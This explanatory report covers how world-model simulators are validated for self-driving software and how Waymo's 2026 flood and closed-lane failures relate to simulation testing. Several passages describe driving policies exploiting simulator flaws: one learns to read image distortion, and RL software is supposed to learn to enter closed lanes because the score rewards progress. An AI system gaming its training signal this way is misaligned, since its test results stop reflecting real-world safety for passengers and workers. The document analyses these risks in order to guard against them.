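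To simulate driving, a model must also keep track of briefly hidden objects and make objects grow correctly as the camera approaches. A model can do one well and the other badly. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026) found that OpenAI's Sora kept partly hidden objects intact, whereas another model, HunyuanVideo, did not keep their size consistent. But Sora made large errors of scale when the camera followed a moving object. In a driving simulator, such errors would give the driving software wrong information about distances.

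Some tests measure whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. According to *SPAR* (2026), the IntPhys 2 benchmark does this for the principles that objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. A model might recognise that a pedestrian can't vanish behind a van and still generate a video in which one does.

The CrashTwin benchmark checks whether momentum and energy behave correctly when generated vehicles crash. Its paper, *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026), points out that a model given the paths of all objects only generates their appearance. OmniDreams and Apollo World mostly work this way, so they depend less on the video model's physics. They still depend on it for anything without a prescribed path, such as a sofa sliding off the roof of a car.

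None of these results tells us how Waymo's model would do, since outsiders can't run it.

### Snow that looks right but has the wrong grip

Suppose that an engineer adds snow to a street where a truck blocks the road 40 metres ahead. The simulated car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, and starts to brake after half a second. To stop, it needs

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate).

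| Road surface | Braking rate | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 7 metres per second squared | 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 metres | Stops about 20 metres short |
| Packed snow | 2 metres per second squared | 6.7 + 45.0 = 51.7 metres | Hits the truck at about 15 miles an hour |

If the simulator adds snow to the pictures but keeps the grip of the dry road, the software passes easily. On a real street with that much snow, it would hit the truck. The simulated car's position is wrong, but the pictures don't reveal this because every frame correctly shows a snowy street from that position. Training in this simulator would be worse than testing in it, because the software could learn that late braking is safe in snow.

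In many simulators, including Apollo World, a vehicle model sets the car's motion and a separate renderer or video model sets the appearance. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes such a simulator from comma.ai, which develops driver-assistance software. The simulator's vehicle model includes delayed steering and wind, and engineers can change its settings without retraining the video model. They would fix the snow example in a simulator like this by lowering the grip in the vehicle model.

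Goff and colleagues told their simulator to move the car half a metre sideways and measured the movement in the generated video. Averaged over 1,500 runs, the video showed less movement than they had asked for. Driving software running in such a simulator would underestimate how far the car had drifted and might correct too little.

If a video model controls the motion as well, it has to infer the road's grip from its appearance. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) tested 12 video models on this kind of task. The correct answers came from two connected simulators. CARLA drew the scenes, and CarSim, which engineers use to study vehicle dynamics, calculated how the car moved. The 10,080 setups combined five vehicles, four levels of grip, three manoeuvres (including emergency braking), four speeds, 14 places and three lighting conditions.

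The team worked out each generated car's movement from the video. They then checked, among other things, whether the acceleration stayed within the limit set by the tyres' grip and whether the motion changed by the right amount when the grip or speed changed. Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the correct simulation's score for the path of the car. On vehicle dynamics, no model reached 92% of the correct simulation's score. The dynamics score combines several checks, so an 8% shortfall doesn't correspond to an 8% error in stopping distance. Measures of visual quality were only weakly related to how realistically the cars moved.

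Grip is also hard to see, since a wet road and an icy one can look alike. An engineer would therefore want to set it directly, or at least read the value the simulator is using. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 works on world models from 2018 to June 2026, of which 163 described a working system. Only six of those 163 showed a way to look up the state of individual objects or physical parameters during a run. The survey concludes that world models can replace traditional simulators for interaction and control in some settings, but still fall short when engineers need guaranteed physics, detailed information about the state of the scene, or long runs that they can reproduce. Its figures exclude Genie 3 because DeepMind hasn't published a formal paper on it.

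### The same software on the road and in simulation

The most direct way to test whether a simulator is good enough is to run the same driving software in matching real and simulated scenes. A quick version uses recorded images. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), a research driving network called UniAD planned its path from real camera images and then from four simulators' versions of the same scenes. The average error in its planned path was 0.76 metres with the real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres with the simulated ones. The shortest time to a collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds. The simulators therefore made the software seem more dangerous than it was with real images.

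This was an open-loop test, which is a serious limitation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found nearly no correlation between the usual open-loop scores and closed-loop scores across a range of driving planners. A planner can therefore do well on recordings and badly when its own decisions affect what happens next. Both kinds of score came from simulation, so the comparison doesn't show which better predicts driving on a road.

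Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a closed-loop comparison with real driving. In *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), its founder, Raquel Urtasun, describes the procedure. Engineers record a real drive and build a digital copy of it, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light. They use the copy to start the simulator, let the same version of the driving software drive for typically tens of seconds, and compare its path with the one the real truck took. The score is

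realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7%. Urtasun argues that comparing whole paths is better than comparing totals, such as the number of times the truck braked hard. These totals could match even if the real truck braked for tyre scraps and the simulated one braked for pedestrians who weren't there.

The method is sound, but the published result is hard to interpret. Urtasun doesn't give the number of tests or say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, the average error can still be large. A truck doing 65 miles an hour covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3% of that is 1.7 metres. An error of this size hardly matters in the direction of travel on an empty road, but sideways it is nearly half a lane. The five examples on the page are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, none of them an emergency,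 with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. Urtasun calls the overall result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, which greatly overstates it.

Nvidia published a similar comparison and gave its sample sizes. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired 138 real drives through intersections and 75 on curved roads with simulated reruns that used the same driving policy. Nvidia later said that the simulator was AlpaSim, which also keeps track of the traffic for OmniDreams. The simulated images came from reconstructions of the recorded streets. For each drive, the team measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it was from the centre of its lane. The correlation between the real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both.

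A high correlation doesn't mean that the values match. If a simulator made every gap two metres too wide, the correlation could still be perfect. Luo and colleagues therefore used the paired drives to correct the simulator's results, and added many cheaper simulated drives to make the estimate more precise:

estimate = average of (real value − β × simulated value) over the paired drives + average of (β × simulated value) over the extra simulated drives

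The number β sets how much weight the simulator gets. A constant error of two metres cancels out, because it appears in both averages with opposite signs. For the closest distance at intersections, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the team would have needed 807 real drives instead of 138 to get the same precision.

With unlimited extra simulated drives, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is 0.9, only 19% remains. In another of the team's experiments, with a four-legged robot, the correlation over 200 real trials was 0.07. More than 99% of the variance remains at that level, so even unlimited simulation would be almost useless. After the team trained a small network to correct the simulator's predictions, the correlation rose to 0.62. A developer therefore has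 to measure the correlation for each new use of a simulator.

Luo and colleagues estimated averages, which they warn may miss safety problems. Suppose a car drives through 1,000 scenes on the road and fails in ten. A simulator in which it never fails would match the road results in 990 scenes, or 99%, but miss all ten failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the numbers of false passes and false failures separately, and reporting results for scenes near the limit apart from routine ones.

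### Training on generated driving

Goff and colleagues trained a driving policy in a learned simulator and put it in customers' cars. Their world model had 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings of real driving. During training, the policy steered in the generated video while another output of the world model supplied the correct response. That part of the model could use where the human driver had ended up a few seconds later to calculate how to steer back after the policy made a mistake.

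The team compared this policy with two others. One learned to copy recorded human driving. The other trained in an older kind of simulator, which estimates the depth of each point in a real image and shifts the pixels to show the scene from a slightly different position.

| Test | Copying recordings | Shifted real images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
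| Kept to its lane in simulation | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed lane changes in simulation | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Time engaged on real roads | Not reported | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Distance engaged on real roads | Not reported | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy that copied recordings had the lowest error on recorded drives but failed most of the simulated driving tests. It had never practised recovering from its own mistakes. The tests ran in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, so what the other two policies learned also worked outside the simulators they trained in.

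The road results cover about two months of driving by 500 users, with 40,026 trips for the world-model policy and 47,047 for the policy trained in the older simulator. They show that a policy trained on generated video can steer a real car well enough for people to keep using it. They don't establish that it is safer, because they measure how much drivers chose to leave the system on, and a human driver was responsible throughout. The policy controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise-control program handled the speed. The two policies differed little, so the world model had at most a modest advantage over the older simulator for ordinary lane keeping.

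Goff and colleagues found that a driving policy can learn to rely on flaws in simulated images. In their older simulator, the images became more distorted as the car moved away from its original path. The policy could use the distortion to work out how far off course it was, but images from a real road don't have this distortion. To prevent this, the team limited how much information about each image could reach the part of the policy that steers. Generated rare events could cause a similar problem. If every generated flood had a slightly smeared horizon, the policy might learn to stop whenever the horizon looks smeared.

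The comma.ai experiment doesn't test whether generated rare events improve driving. Engineers could test this by training two copies of the same software, one on ordinary driving and the other on ordinary driving plus generated floods, and comparing them on recordings of real floods. They should also compare them on wet but passable streets, to check that the copy trained on floods hasn't learned to stop for puddles. Waymo says it uses generated scenes for training but hasn't published a comparison like this.

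### Checking scenes that nobody has recorded

All the comparisons above start from something that happened on a real road. This is a problem for a simulator whose main purpose is to generate rare events, because engineers have the least real data for the scenes they most want to simulate. A high score on lane changes is little evidence that the simulator would be realistic in a scene with an elephant on the road, and the error may well be greater for scenes less like the driving data.

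An obvious remedy is to test the simulator on rare events that a fleet has recorded, just as a test of generated lidar could use horses in place of elephants. Engineers would remove every recording of, say, wrong-way drivers from the simulator's driving data before training it, then give it the first few frames of those recordings and have it generate the rest. They would then run the software version the car was using at the time in the generated encounters and check whether it brakes and steers as the real car did.

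Waymo has driven enough miles to try this. In the earlier example of a thousand kinds of one-in-a-billion event, its 300 million miles would probably include about 260 of the kinds. Engineers could hold back some of those to estimate how well the simulator handles the other 740. But the sample would be small. Even if the simulated and real outcomes matched in all of 20 independent events, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Recorded events also tend to be less unusual than unrecorded ones, so the simulator might do worse on the rest.

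Engineers can also generate an unfamiliar scene first and then build it, as Google DeepMind has done with robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. On familiar tasks, the adapted model ranked eight versions of the robot's software accurately. The team then used an image editor to add new items to the starting scenes, such as a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, like a toy elephant. They recreated the edited scenes with real objects and tested five versions of the software in them.

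For the strongest version of the software, the simulator correctly predicted which kinds of change would reduce its success rate most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though across only a few conditions. This is good evidence that a general video model can help predict how software will handle objects missing from its training, which is close to what Waymo wants from Genie 3. But the predicted success rates were too low, so the simulator was better at comparing versions than at estimating how often one would succeed. Versions were also harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because all of the versions did badly. Each run lasted eight seconds, and in some runs new objects suddenly appeared.

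Waymo could stage some rare scenes on a closed road, such as a truck blocking the way or an inflatable elephant, but it couldn't stage a tornado. Another option is to simulate only the hazard. In Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a real truck drives on a test track while the simulator inserts virtual hazards into its live camera and lidar data. The truck's brakes and tyres are real, so the test avoids errors from modelling grip. On a snowy track, the stopping distance would be right even if the truck was braking for a simulated elephant. The elephant's appearance and behaviour would still need checking.

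How much checking a simulated result needs also depends on how engineers use it. The DeepMind team searched its simulator for unsafe behaviour and found a run in which the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors on it. When the team set up the same scene with real props, the robot did the same thing. The simulator's success rates were too low, but the team could still confirm this failure directly. A simulated pass is harder to confirm. If a simulated car avoids an elephant a thousand times, one successful real test with an inflatable elephant can't show that the other 999 results were right.

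## Flooded roads and freeway work zones, two failures of Waymo's cars in 2026

On 20 April, about ten weeks after Waymo published its clip of a flooded cul-de-sac, an empty Waymo car drove into flood water on a real road in San Antonio. That spring and again in the autumn, Waymo's cars also drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo built the simulator for rare events such as floods, but construction zones are common.

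### The flooded road in San Antonio

The road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

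On the same day, Waymo tightened its weather rules and changed its maps to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation Waymo Driver. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) points out that Waymo in effect disclosed the size of its US fleet for the first time with this figure. Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software and operating rules remotely, so they didn't have to go to a garage.

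The new restrictions kept cars away from floods but didn't change what a car would do if it came to one. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. Waymo said in a statement printed by Traffic Technology Today that it was "working to implement additional software safeguards".

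Waymo's cars don't record floods while the restrictions keep them away, so the company will depend more on simulation and staged tests if it eventually wants the cars to handle flood water.

### Detecting water and deciding to stop

According to Waymo's recall report, the defect is that a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The software in San Antonio had therefore detected the water but did not stop the car.

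A realistic flood scene is a good test of whether the software notices water. To test the decision, engineers also have to define the right action, and the scene doesn't do that for them. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the water is too deep. Call the harm of driving into deep water D, and the harm of stopping for water that turns out to be shallow S. The expected harm is p · D if the car drives on and (1 − p) · S if it stops, so it should stop when

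p > S / (S + D).

If engineers treat driving into deep water as a thousand times worse than a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 0.1%. If they treat it as four times worse, the threshold is 20%. A car that estimates a 10% chance will therefore stop under the first weighting and drive on under the second, even with the same sensor data. Slowing down gives the sensors more time to improve the estimate, but the car must eventually stop or drive through.

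The right threshold also depends on the road. A car that stops in its lane on a 40 mph road may be hit from behind, which makes S larger. Software that gave this risk too much weight could slow on faster roads without stopping, as the recall report describes. This is only one possible explanation, since the report doesn't give a reason for the behaviour.

Engineers also have to decide how to score each run. A rule that cars must slow down for standing water would be too weak, because the San Antonio car would have passed.

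The simulator could reveal the mistake by showing what happens to the car, but only if it models the forces of the water. If a 2,200-kilogram car has a flat underside of 8 square metres, 17 centimetres above the road, every 10 centimetres of water above that level adds an upward force equal to the weight of 800 kilograms, as long as the water stays outside the car.

| Depth of water | Weight left on the tyres |
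|---|---|
| 17 cm | 2,200 kg |
| 27 cm | 1,400 kg |
| 37 cm | 600 kg |
| About 45 cm | None, and the car floats |

Rising water takes weight off the tyres, and their grip falls roughly in proportion, so a current can push the car off the road well before it floats. If the simulator treats the flood as a wet road, the simulated car will make it through half a metre of moving water. Simulated snow with the grip of dry asphalt has the same problem. The depth is also hard to judge from the pictures, because muddy water looks much the same at 27 centimetres deep as at 45.

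Waymo's simulated cul-de-sac is easier to handle than many real floods because the floating furniture shows that the water is deep. It also isn't a higher-speed road. Software with this defect could stop correctly in every version of the cul-de-sac and still drive into the water in San Antonio. To find the defect, engineers would have had to simulate a flood on a faster road, and preferably vary the depth, the light and the traffic behind the car.

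Finding the defect in simulation wouldn't have taken many runs. If one in a hundred randomly varied floods exposed it, 300 independent runs would miss it only about 5% of the time. Waymo cites tens of billions of simulated miles, so it is unlikely to have missed the defect for lack of runs. A likelier reason would be that the simulations left out fast roads or that the scoring rule accepted slowing down.

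### Construction zones in April and May

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two kinds of failure that followed. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked them off. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a car that sped through a construction zone in May with a couple on board and police in pursuit.

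None of the 13 entries led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closures. Waymo says the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. For example, a car might move into a coned-off lane to avoid debris or a vehicle drifting towards it. As in San Antonio, better detection alone would not correct such a decision.

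The remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, slowed the car when it might already be in one, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Other changes helped Waymo identify planned closures in advance and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Freeway rides returned in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The cars may have driven on freeways without public passengers in the weeks between.

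### The autumn entries and California's order

Wilkins reports that, despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. That count presumably includes three cars that drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Also on 6 November, Waymo changed its software so its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

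California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents followed the spring's restrictions and corrections. The order became public on 17 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

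On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It included the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. At the end of the month, Rivers reported that the company was keeping its cars off freeways while it continued to work on a remedy.

The order will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. It covers driverless testing as well as rides, so Waymo can't collect that evidence by sending empty cars back onto California's freeways. It can still use simulation and closed tracks, and presumably cars with a person at the wheel.

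### Common ingredients, less common combinations

Closed lanes are far more common than one-in-a-billion events. From 1 October to 9 November, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 23 million miles at its earlier pace of 4 million a week. Eleven entries in that distance is about one every 2 million miles, counting city streets as well as freeways. The cars must have passed far more closures without entering them, so Waymo should have plenty of recordings of cones, signs and construction trucks, and didn't need a model trained on internet video to learn what they look like.

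Waymo says the closed-lane recall stems from "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Such circumstances can be combinations of ordinary events. If a car passes a lane closure every 1,000 freeway miles, and one closure in 500 also has a hazard that makes the closed lane look like the way out, the car meets both together once in 500,000 miles. A fleet driving a million freeway miles a week would meet them about twice a week. Engineers who tested cones and sudden hazards in separate scenes would not see whether the software enters a closed lane to avoid a hazard.

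The World Model's layout control seems well suited to building these combinations. An engineer could take a recorded drive past a row of cones, have a truck swerve towards the Waymo car, and repeat the run with the truck a little closer each time. A simple simulator such as Waymax might be enough for errors of priority, because the software can choose the wrong lane even when it knows exactly where the cones are.

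Simulating the Phoenix failures requires realistic sensor data, including legible signs. Genie 3 has trouble rendering text. Unless Waymo's further training fixed this, a car might drive past a simulated "ramp closed" sign because the text is illegible.

Twelve of the 13 spring entries also happened on just two days. The cars run largely the same software, so a closure that causes an error in one may well cause it in the next. That repetition puts construction workers at greater risk, but it also makes the error easier to reproduce. Engineers can start a simulation from each recording and check whether new software stays out of the lane. As with Tesla's reruns of old failures, a pass would be only weak evidence that the software could handle a later closure with a different arrangement of cones.

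### Why a closed lane can look like a good choice

Cones mark a lane as closed without physically blocking it. The lane is often smooth, empty asphalt, and the gaps between the cones can be several car lengths long, so the lidar data will correctly show that a car has room to drive through.

The 13 entries in spring and the 11 in autumn caused no collisions, so a simulator that scored drives only on collisions would have passed all 24. If the score also rewarded progress, a car might score higher in the closed lane, where it can overtake the queue beside it. Software trained on that score by reinforcement learning could learn to enter closed lanes on purpose, especially if the simulated construction zones contained cones but no workers.

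Waymo's AI reviewer, the Critic, also checks whether the driving is legal, but it has to recognise that the lane is closed. If it misses the same cones as the driving software, it won't flag the violation. Engineers who lay out the scene themselves can avoid this by recording which lane is closed and having a simple program count every entry into it as a failure. A scene generated from a sentence or a dashcam video has no such record unless somebody adds one.

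Another November recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. To test a fix, engineers need a simulator that keeps the officer in place while something like a bus passes in front. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

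### Whether simulation missed these failures

Waymo's reports on the flood and the spring construction zones don't mention simulation. They are consistent with several explanations, each of which would need a different correction.

| What may have happened | What Waymo's simulation records would show | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody simulated the situation | No floods on fast roads, or no cones combined with another hazard | The choice of scenes |
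| Waymo simulated it badly | Runs that the software passed, because the scene, the physics or the scoring was wrong | The simulator or the scoring |
| The lesson didn't transfer | Failures, then passes after retraining, then a failure on the road | The training, and tests on new versions of the scene |
| Waymo knew of the failure but had no fix ready | Failures that were still unresolved when the cars drove | The decision about where and when to drive |

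Only the second explanation would be clear evidence of a fault in the simulator. If nobody simulated a flood on a fast road, the World Model might still have been able to depict one well.

Waymo may not have had time between the announcement and the San Antonio flood to build flood scenes, retrain the software and install it in the cars. This explanation is weaker for November, nine months after the announcement and five months after the first construction-zone recall. By then Waymo had real recordings of the failure, a known cause and a simulator that can alter recorded drives. Whatever testing it did before returning to freeways, simulated or not, was not enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes.

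Waymo's cars also responded to school buses at first and then did the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came later. Waymo had declined in February to say whether it had simulated the school bus cases.

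### Waymo's response, and the failures that never happened

In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Waymo calls its two November recall filings "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it expands into more complex driving. It also says its cars make roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction and error. Popa reports that the company was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

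The public hears about it when a car enters a flooded road, but nobody outside the company knows when engineers find a fault in simulation and correct it before release. Suppose one version of the software began with 1,000 faults and simulation removed 990, while another began with 20 and simulation removed 10. The simulator would have been far more useful in the first case, but both versions would have ten faults left to show up on the road, and outsiders would see the same number of recalls.

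So we can't infer from a handful of failures how many others the simulator has prevented. But some serious ones did get past all of Waymo's checks, and one kind returned after a correction. The rates of failure before and after Waymo adopted the World Model are hard to compare, because the company has also been adding cities and sending its cars onto freeways, where they can fail in new ways. A more informative record would list the faults engineers found in simulation, with the date of each and whether the same fault later appeared on the road.

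## How simulated driving is used as evidence of safety

Before a new version of its software has driven many miles on its own, Waymo has to decide whether that version may carry passengers. Simulation supplies part of the evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists simulation, closed-course testing and public-road testing as the three basic ways to test the whole system, and the company still combines them.

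### How simulation enters Waymo's decisions

Waymo describes its development as two loops, each involving the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, the AI system that grades driving. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in simulation. The outer loop starts on the road:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the Driver on them.
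3. The new version drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the version if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The separate software layer that checks the Driver's planned paths may be less independent than Waymo's term for it, "hard backstop", suggests. According to Waymo's December 2025 description, the model that proposes a path also produces some of the signals used to check it. If that model mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, the check could fail too.

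The safety review in step 4 has twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out on Waymo's behalf. Simulation matters most for these three:

- **Collision avoidance.** Engineers test the Driver in conflicts that other road users start, such as a car running a red light. They compare it with a model of a sober human who is watching the road. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.
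- **Predicted collision risk.** Engineers estimate how many crashes of each severity the cars will have per million miles, and compare this with human rates. They combine real collisions and near misses with simulated reruns of events from testing and past service.
- **High severity.** Engineers list the foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, check how the Driver does in them, and track how often new ones turn up.

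Comparing the Driver with a model of a human driver helps engineers score crashes that nobody could have avoided. If a pedestrian steps out five metres in front of a car doing 30 miles an hour, neither the Driver nor a careful person can stop in time. In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, a more realistic model of a careful driver developed with the Dutch university TU Delft (Waymo, 2026).

Scenes from the World Model would fit best under collision avoidance and high severity, though Waymo hasn't said which criteria use them.

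Waymo's managers make the decision by weighing the results together, because adding up all the risks in one number is "not currently achievable", according to Favarò and colleagues. Their paper gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how well the Driver has to do in simulation.

Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision. It also limits how many miles the fleet may drive with the new version, divides those miles among cities, and sets how quickly the version spreads through the fleet. These limits reduce the number of crashes if the simulator has missed a fault. Suppose a fault causes one crash per million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about four such crashes a week, but the expected number in the first 100,000 miles is only 0.1. However, those miles would probably not reveal the fault, since there is about a 90% chance that they contain no such crash.

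In a new city, Waymo first compares the Driver's performance with a proven baseline and looks for local differences, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). It adjusts the software where necessary and checks the result with real driving and simulation. It then offers driverless rides to employees first and to the public later. In July 2026 Waymo was about to begin employee rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver.

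Waymo prepared for freeways in a similar way, with closed-course and simulation testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Despite this testing, its cars entered closed lanes the following spring.

### Why a pass rate is not a risk estimate

The risk of a driving system is a sum over all the situations it can meet:

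risk = Σ (how often the situation occurs × chance that the car fails in it × harm if it fails)

The pass rate in simulated encounters with elephants estimates the middle factor for that one situation. The example below uses invented numbers and counts a minor-injury crash as one unit of harm.

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Chance of failure | Harm per failure | Risk per million miles |
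|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Elephant on the road | 0.001 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 0.002 |

This car fails in half of its encounters with elephants and almost never fails at left turns, but left turns contribute five times as much risk. Engineers would reduce total risk more by halving the failures at left turns than by eliminating the failures with elephants.

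The overall pass rate depends mostly on which scenes the engineers choose. If a car passes every left-turn scene but only about half of the scenes with an elephant, it will pass about 75% of a test with equal numbers of each. It will pass about 95% of a test with nine left-turn scenes for every elephant scene.

Rare events can still add up to a lot of harm. A thousand different hazards with the same figures as the elephant would add 2 units of harm per million miles, 200 times as much as the left turns. This is a good reason to build a simulator like Waymo's. But to estimate the real total, engineers need to know how many kinds of hazard there are and how often each occurs.

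Developers can't use a simulator to measure how often a car would meet an elephant on real roads, because they choose how often one appears in the simulation. They have to get the real frequencies of events from sources such as fleet recordings, weather records and police reports. If the fleet has never met an event, its recordings give only an upper limit on the frequency. For example, if 300 million miles include no elephant, the true frequency is probably below one per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence, but it could be one per billion or one per trillion.

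The failure rate within one kind of situation also depends on how common each version of it is. If the car fails in 1% of floods by day and 11% at night, a test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 6%. If only 10% of the floods the car will encounter on real roads are at night, the true rate is 2%.

Waymo's predicted collision rate avoids much of this problem because it starts from events on the road, which occur at their natural frequency. Another approach starts from real crashes. Waymo cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Driver in place of one of the people involved. The Driver avoided every crash when it replaced the person who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other person.

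Those crashes all happened, so nobody had to guess whether such events occur. But people caused them, so the study can't reveal mistakes that the software might make and people seldom do, such as several cars in a row driving between the same cones.

### One generator for both training and testing

Testing on scenes kept out of training doesn't catch software that has learned a peculiarity of the generator, because the test scenes share it.

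Suppose a generator always draws ripples on flood water, but only 60% of real floods have them. Software that learned to stop for ripples would stop at every simulated flood, including ones it had not seen in training, but would drive into 40% of real floods. If it passed 1,000 simulated tests in a row, the usual statistics would put its failure rate below 0.3%. That estimate would be correct for the generator's floods but far too low for real ones, and another million simulated runs would make it more precise without correcting the error.

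It would be more worrying if a simulator tended to make dangerous situations end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this with videos of real accidents. When continuing the videos from half a second before the collision, two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, generated a crash in only 9% and 12% of continuations. The team's own model, trained on accident videos, did so in 86%. It also generated crashes in 8% of continuations of accident-free clips from the same collection. Real crashes are far rarer, so the model is unsuitable for estimating a crash rate, but it would at least expose the driving software to simulated crashes.

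The behavior of simulated drivers can also hide risks in both training and testing. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a simulated car braked in front of another car controlled by a standard model of human driving. With the model's default settings, the cars never collided because the follower always kept a large gap. The study therefore used a range of drivers from timid to aggressive, and measured how small the gap became as well as counting crashes. Driving software trained only with followers that keep a large gap could learn that sudden braking is harmless, and a test with the same followers would not reveal the error.

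Waymo's three systems may also share errors because the company adapted the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as an advantage: "The power is in unity." Although an improvement to that model can benefit all three systems, a gap in it could cause the Driver to overlook a hazard, the Simulator to rarely produce that hazard, and the Critic to miss the Driver's mistake.

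As a hypothetical example, if each of the three systems independently missed 1% of hazards, all three would miss the same one only once in a million. But if a tenth of the Driver's misses came from a gap that the other two shared, all three would miss about one hazard in a thousand. The World Model comes from Genie 3, so some of its errors may differ from the Driver's, but outsiders can't tell how many.

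The most useful safeguard is to keep some real recordings for testing only. Recordings of a few dozen real floods would quickly show whether the software stops for water only when it has ripples. Engineers could also train with one kind of simulator and test with another, such as a hand-built world, where water has ripples only if somebody has added them. Training with one video model and testing with another would be a weaker check, since both may have learned from much of the same internet video.

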